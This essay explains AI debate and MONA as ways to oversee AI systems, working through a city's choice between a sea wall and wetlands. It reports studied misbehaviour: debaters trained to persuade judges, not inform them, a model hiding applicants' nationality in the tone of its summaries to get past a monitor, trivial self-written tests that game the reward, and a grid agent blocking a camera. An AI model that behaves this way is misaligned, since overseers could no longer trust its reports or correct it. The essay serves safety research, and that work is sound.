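The judge can only pick the forecast that seems more likely to her, which will often be the one closer to what she already expected. Suppose both debaters believe the chance of a flood is 0.35. The trainer uses many judges, whose own estimates are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 because most of them know that the city has flooded badly once in 140 years. Each judge picks the debater whose number is closer to her own estimate.

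1. Alice reports 0.35 and Bob reports 0.25. Every judge's impression is closer to Bob's number, so he always wins.
2. Training strengthens whatever wins, so Alice learns to go lower. If she reports 0.24 against Bob's 0.25, she wins over about 73 per cent of the judges.
3. Bob replies with 0.23, and they undercut each other until both report 0.20, the middle of the judges' impressions. Anyone who goes lower starts to lose.
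4. With equal numbers, a debater can gain only by making a better impression, so training begins to select whatever arguments judges find convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems shifted people's opinions on policy further than elite human debaters did in one-to-one text conversations.

The true chance of a flood doesn't affect these steps, so the debaters would settle on 0.20 even if it were 0.05 or 0.60. The mayor then hears that the wetlands are as safe as the wall, which also has a flood chance of 0.20, and chooses the wetlands because they cost less.

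In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe. He contrasted, for example, persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. A system can learn to persuade by trial and error because the result is soon known, but it can't learn that way whether its advice served someone well over a lifetime. The flood debate has the same problem, because the trainer can measure the verdict the same day but nobody can measure the flood.

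Christiano added, in reply to readers, that a system trained to make videos people rate as acceptable might keep making fine-looking ones after things had gone badly wrong. Transcripts of the trained debates would probably look fine too, with accurate quotations from real surveys. Christiano was describing the most likely way to fail, and he expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

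### Errors that an opponent can expose

The opponent in a debate can prevent this when the judge can recognise the error. Suppose Bob says that a restored wetland on another coast has held for fifty years, and Alice produces the county's accounts, which show that engineers rebuilt it twice. The judge can read the accounts, so Bob loses, and training discourages him from using that example again.

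Alice has a harder task if the judge already believes something false. Irving and colleagues describe belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or telling judges to think about what is known instead of what they believe. A majority vote would make things worse in the example above. The judges lean the same way, so the debater nearer to 0.20 would win almost every time instead of 73 per cent of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

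If both debaters and the judge share an error, nobody exposes it. Suppose all three trust a published figure for how fast marsh plants trap sediment, and the figure is too high. Alice would win by attacking it, but she believes it. AI debaters may be especially likely to share errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a UK AISI paper about using AI systems for safety research, argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people. The version posted online adds that debate may fail on tasks that are hard to supervise, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

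The paper also argues that training tends to leave an AI system with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose Bob starts with ten false arguments for the wetlands, and Alice can refute nine. After enough training he uses only the tenth. His debates now contain fewer refuted claims, so a trainer who looked only at those would think he had become more honest.

### Letting a debater say that nobody knows

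The trainer could stop requiring a verdict on the forecast. Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice could not offset, or make hard to weigh, by citing an advantage of Alaska.

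A small game illustrates justified ignorance. One player wants the final score to be high and the other wants it low. The debaters disagree about whether the score will be at most 4 if both players play well. They may show the judge only two moves, but some lines of play take three.

- In one version, the low player can always answer by ending the game at 4 or at 2. Some three-move lines exist, but the low player never has to enter them. Two moves settle the question, and a debater who claims ignorance loses.
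- In the other version, the high player can open towards a position where the low player must either end the game at 10 or allow a third move. The 10 doesn't show that the score is at most 4, and the third move is off limits. The true value is 5, but nobody can show that in two moves, so a claim of ignorance wins.

A claim that nobody can know the answer has to survive an opponent who is trying to settle the question quickly. For some questions about the coast, the opponent would succeed. If Alice said that nobody can know whether the ground will carry a wall, Bob could win by citing the soil survey.

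Bob can't show the judge anything that settles whether there will be a flood by 2056. Whichever debater first says the question can't be settled today will win, and training will teach both to say it every time. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that we can never know anything for certain. They add that a trainer will notice if debaters claim ignorance so often that she learns nothing, but may not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing it out.

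The judge could reward a debater who is only partly ignorant for giving a range instead of refusing to answer. Alice might say that the evidence supports any chance from 0.15 to 0.45. Bob would win if he found a fact that ruled out part of that range, such as an engineers' study showing that the coast was high-risk. But someone has to decide whether such a study rules out 0.15, and this is again a judgment about how much weight the evidence deserves. The judge can also punish a misleading statement without answering the question, as Irving and colleagues recommend. Bob would then lose for hiding the rebuilt wetland even if the forecast stayed open. The debate would give the mayor a less misleading set of facts, but she would have to choose between the plans without a verdict.

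### Verdicts that depend on a few answers

A debate may also end in a confident verdict that depends on one or two doubtful answers from the judge. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It then lets Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than a share ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such replacement.

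In a discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, a member of its alignment team described a version of debate that reports uncertainty instead of naming a winner if changing some small share of the human answers would flip the verdict.

Suppose the debaters could ask the judge 200 questions about the coast, and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob may rewrite two answers. Alice claims that the ground can carry a wall, because five separate borings found firm clay. Bob rewrites two of those answers, but the other three still support her, so the claim stands. She then claims that the chance of a flood behind the wetlands is above 0.30, which depends on the judge's answer that the old flood record no longer describes the coast. Bob rewrites that one answer, the estimated chance falls to about 0.19, and the protocol reports uncertainty.

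Bob only has to see which answers the verdict depends on, not which ones are wrong, so this rule can catch a mistake he shares with Alice and the judge. That makes it more useful here than an ordinary opponent. But it can't catch a mistake about something nobody asked about, and it assumes mistakes are rare. A judge who underestimates sea level rise will answer dozens of questions wrongly in the same direction, and two rewrites won't cover them.

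Someone also has to choose the set of questions that ε is a share of. UK AISI distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the ones that trained debaters end up asking. The debaters might steer towards strange questions that rarely come up in ordinary life, and people could be wrong about nearly all of those while still being right about 99 per cent of normal questions. A reader raised the opposite worry, that Bob may have too much power. If the 200 questions were part of a pool of 100,000 about every coast in the world, Bob could change 1,000 answers, including all 200 about this city, and Alice would never win.

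ε is no easier to choose, because many of these questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Replies to this objection suggest paying for slower, more expert answers on a sample of questions to get some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. They also suggest raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. The reply that proposes this calls it less than amazing, since the safety margin then depends on how large an ε the developer can use without halting progress. Slower, more expert answers would help with the soil survey, but less with the flood in 2056, where the experts' answers are forecasts too.

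In practice, Bob can't write out his choice for every possible question, so UK AISI proposes freezing a copy of him, named Cliff, before the debate starts. The trainer asks Cliff about each question as it comes up, resets him every time so that he can't adapt, and checks a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out his whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard. UK AISI also isn't sure what the rule guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

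Under this rule, most debates about 2056 would probably end with an uncertain verdict, as they would if debaters could always claim ignorance. But the trainer would at least learn which answers the verdict depended on, and could spend her money checking those.

### Using debate where mistakes are cheap

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, which UK AISI published in 2025, allows the system to make mistakes, as long as they are rare and no small number of them can do serious harm. To make this case, a developer would have to defend four claims.

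1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. When debaters play that well, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small share ε of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below ε while people use the system, because training continues throughout.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch describes an AI company that uses the system for its own research. One copy answers researchers' questions. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. A version of the system debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

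UK AISI assumes that every mistake is as harmful as possible, as if the system were choosing its errors to sabotage the research. The risk then depends on how many mistakes it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before the reset, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage is about 0.4 per cent if it requires five bad actions, and 63 per cent if it requires only one.

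In the city's choice between a wall and wetlands, a single decision could do great harm. UK AISI says that the fourth claim fails by definition when a few decisions can do great harm. The third fails too, because it relies on correcting the system before mistakes add up. *Low stakes alignment*, by Christiano, explicitly requires that people can keep collecting data and retraining, so that the system's behaviour changes before anything irreversibly bad happens. Retraining could not use the outcome of the mayor's decision until after the flood.

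Forecasts also weaken the second claim. UK AISI suggests testing human judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but admits that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. The developer doesn't know ε for a distant forecast. Running many debates and accepting only a unanimous result doesn't solve this, because debates that rely on the same mistaken sediment figure will all go wrong.

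Debate remains suitable for forecasts whose errors are small and show up soon. The city could let a debate-trained system decide which of its forty pumps to service each week. A bad decision leads to a repair, and the trainer learns about it within weeks. UK AISI hopes to extend the argument to higher stakes, for example by having the system generate many candidate actions and checking them before it takes any. It is far from confident that this will work, and for now the restriction to small, quickly discovered errors excludes the decision the mayor most wants help with.

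### Steps that the city can undo

The mayor could try to split her large decision into smaller ones. She might restore a trial strip of wetland, reserve the land for a wall, and decide in 2031 after measuring how fast the strip erodes. The debaters would then argue about the next five years, and the trainer could score them in 2031.

Whether the trial is worth running depends on the forecasts that the debate failed to settle. Earlier, Alice and Bob each said how their forecast would change if the belt lost more than 30 metres by 2031. Alice puts the chance of a flood behind the wetlands at 0.42 if the belt erodes that much and 0.28 if it doesn't. The wall's 0.20 is better in both cases, so the trial can't change her choice. Bob puts the chance at 0.28 and 0.18, so he would prefer the wall only if the belt erodes that much. He thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the trial will show the city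 that it needs the wall, and building it would then lower the flood risk by 8 points. On his forecasts, the trial therefore lowers the risk by 1.6 points on average, which is worth about 16 million dollars if a flood would cost a billion.

Waiting costs more than that. Suppose the old defences leave a flood chance of 1.4 per cent a year, about twice the chance behind a new wall. Keeping them for five more years adds about 3.4 percentage points to the risk of a flood, or 34 million dollars in expected losses. These figures leave out the price of the defences, and a city with a lower risk today might do better to wait. A small trial may also miss what matters, since streets that stay dry behind young wetlands in ordinary storms may still flood in a severe one. Some defences, such as a sea wall, can't be tried in part because half a wall doesn't keep out the sea.

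### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Small steps create a new problem if an AI system plans them. Suppose a system manages the coast for years, and the trainer rewards it each year for dry streets. It might learn to move the water gauges uphill in the second year and collect high rewards from then on. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, because the trick takes at least two steps to raise the reward. The title is short for their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

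Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for the sum of the rewards that follow,

r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …,

so moving the gauges pays off later. MONA trains it to choose each action for

r<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>1</sub>,

where A<sub>1</sub> is the overseer's own estimate of how much this action will help in future. The system is short-sighted, and all the foresight comes from the overseer. It gains nothing in the second year from high readings in the third, so it moves the gauges only if the overseer thinks that this is a good idea. She doesn't have to detect the trick. The method also suits forecasts because the reward doesn't wait for the outcome.

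Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards.

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on separate, better tests. Under MONA its measured reward was lower and its code was better.
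- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A second model penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model hid the information in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. Under MONA it scored about as well as it could without that knowledge.
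- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, a camera ended the game once it saw a box fall into a hole. A system that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. The short-sighted system pushed in one box, as intended.

In the grid world, the researchers also added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Better estimates gave more reliable behaviour, but even with large errors they could find a planning horizon that worked well without the trick. These are small, artificial tasks, and two of them have only two steps.

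Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on an outcome. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its decision as the score. The system learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. This conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, who showed raters a simulated outcome so that a chatbot couldn't get a better rating by raising false hopes. Hindsight helps when a single statement misleads the rater, while judging the plan in advance helps when a system can shape the outcome the rater will see.

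MONA gives up some performance in return, since by design it earns less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it would find the best possible plan if the overseer's foresight were perfect, and that with an expert's foresight it does at least as well as copying the expert. But it would rarely, if ever, discover a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo used to startle top players in 2016, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Christiano described the same choice in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason nobody understands. People can accept the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend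 MONA for the systems of the time, since developers could still notice and correct most cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues show that a system trained with this method still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Bob does this when he persuades the judge that the wetlands are safe, and the method doesn't prevent it because it takes only one step. The overseer could delegate the estimate to a research team or a prediction market, but then she has to worry about whether they are predicting the right thing. A market on whether the gauges will show dry streets in 2031 would give a high price to a plan that moves the gauges, even if the streets still flood.

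Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm. An engineer can judge reasonably well whether to approve the next month's planting on a trial strip. But approving the wall or the full belt requires a thirty-year forecast, and the system learns to recommend whatever fits what she already believes about 2056.
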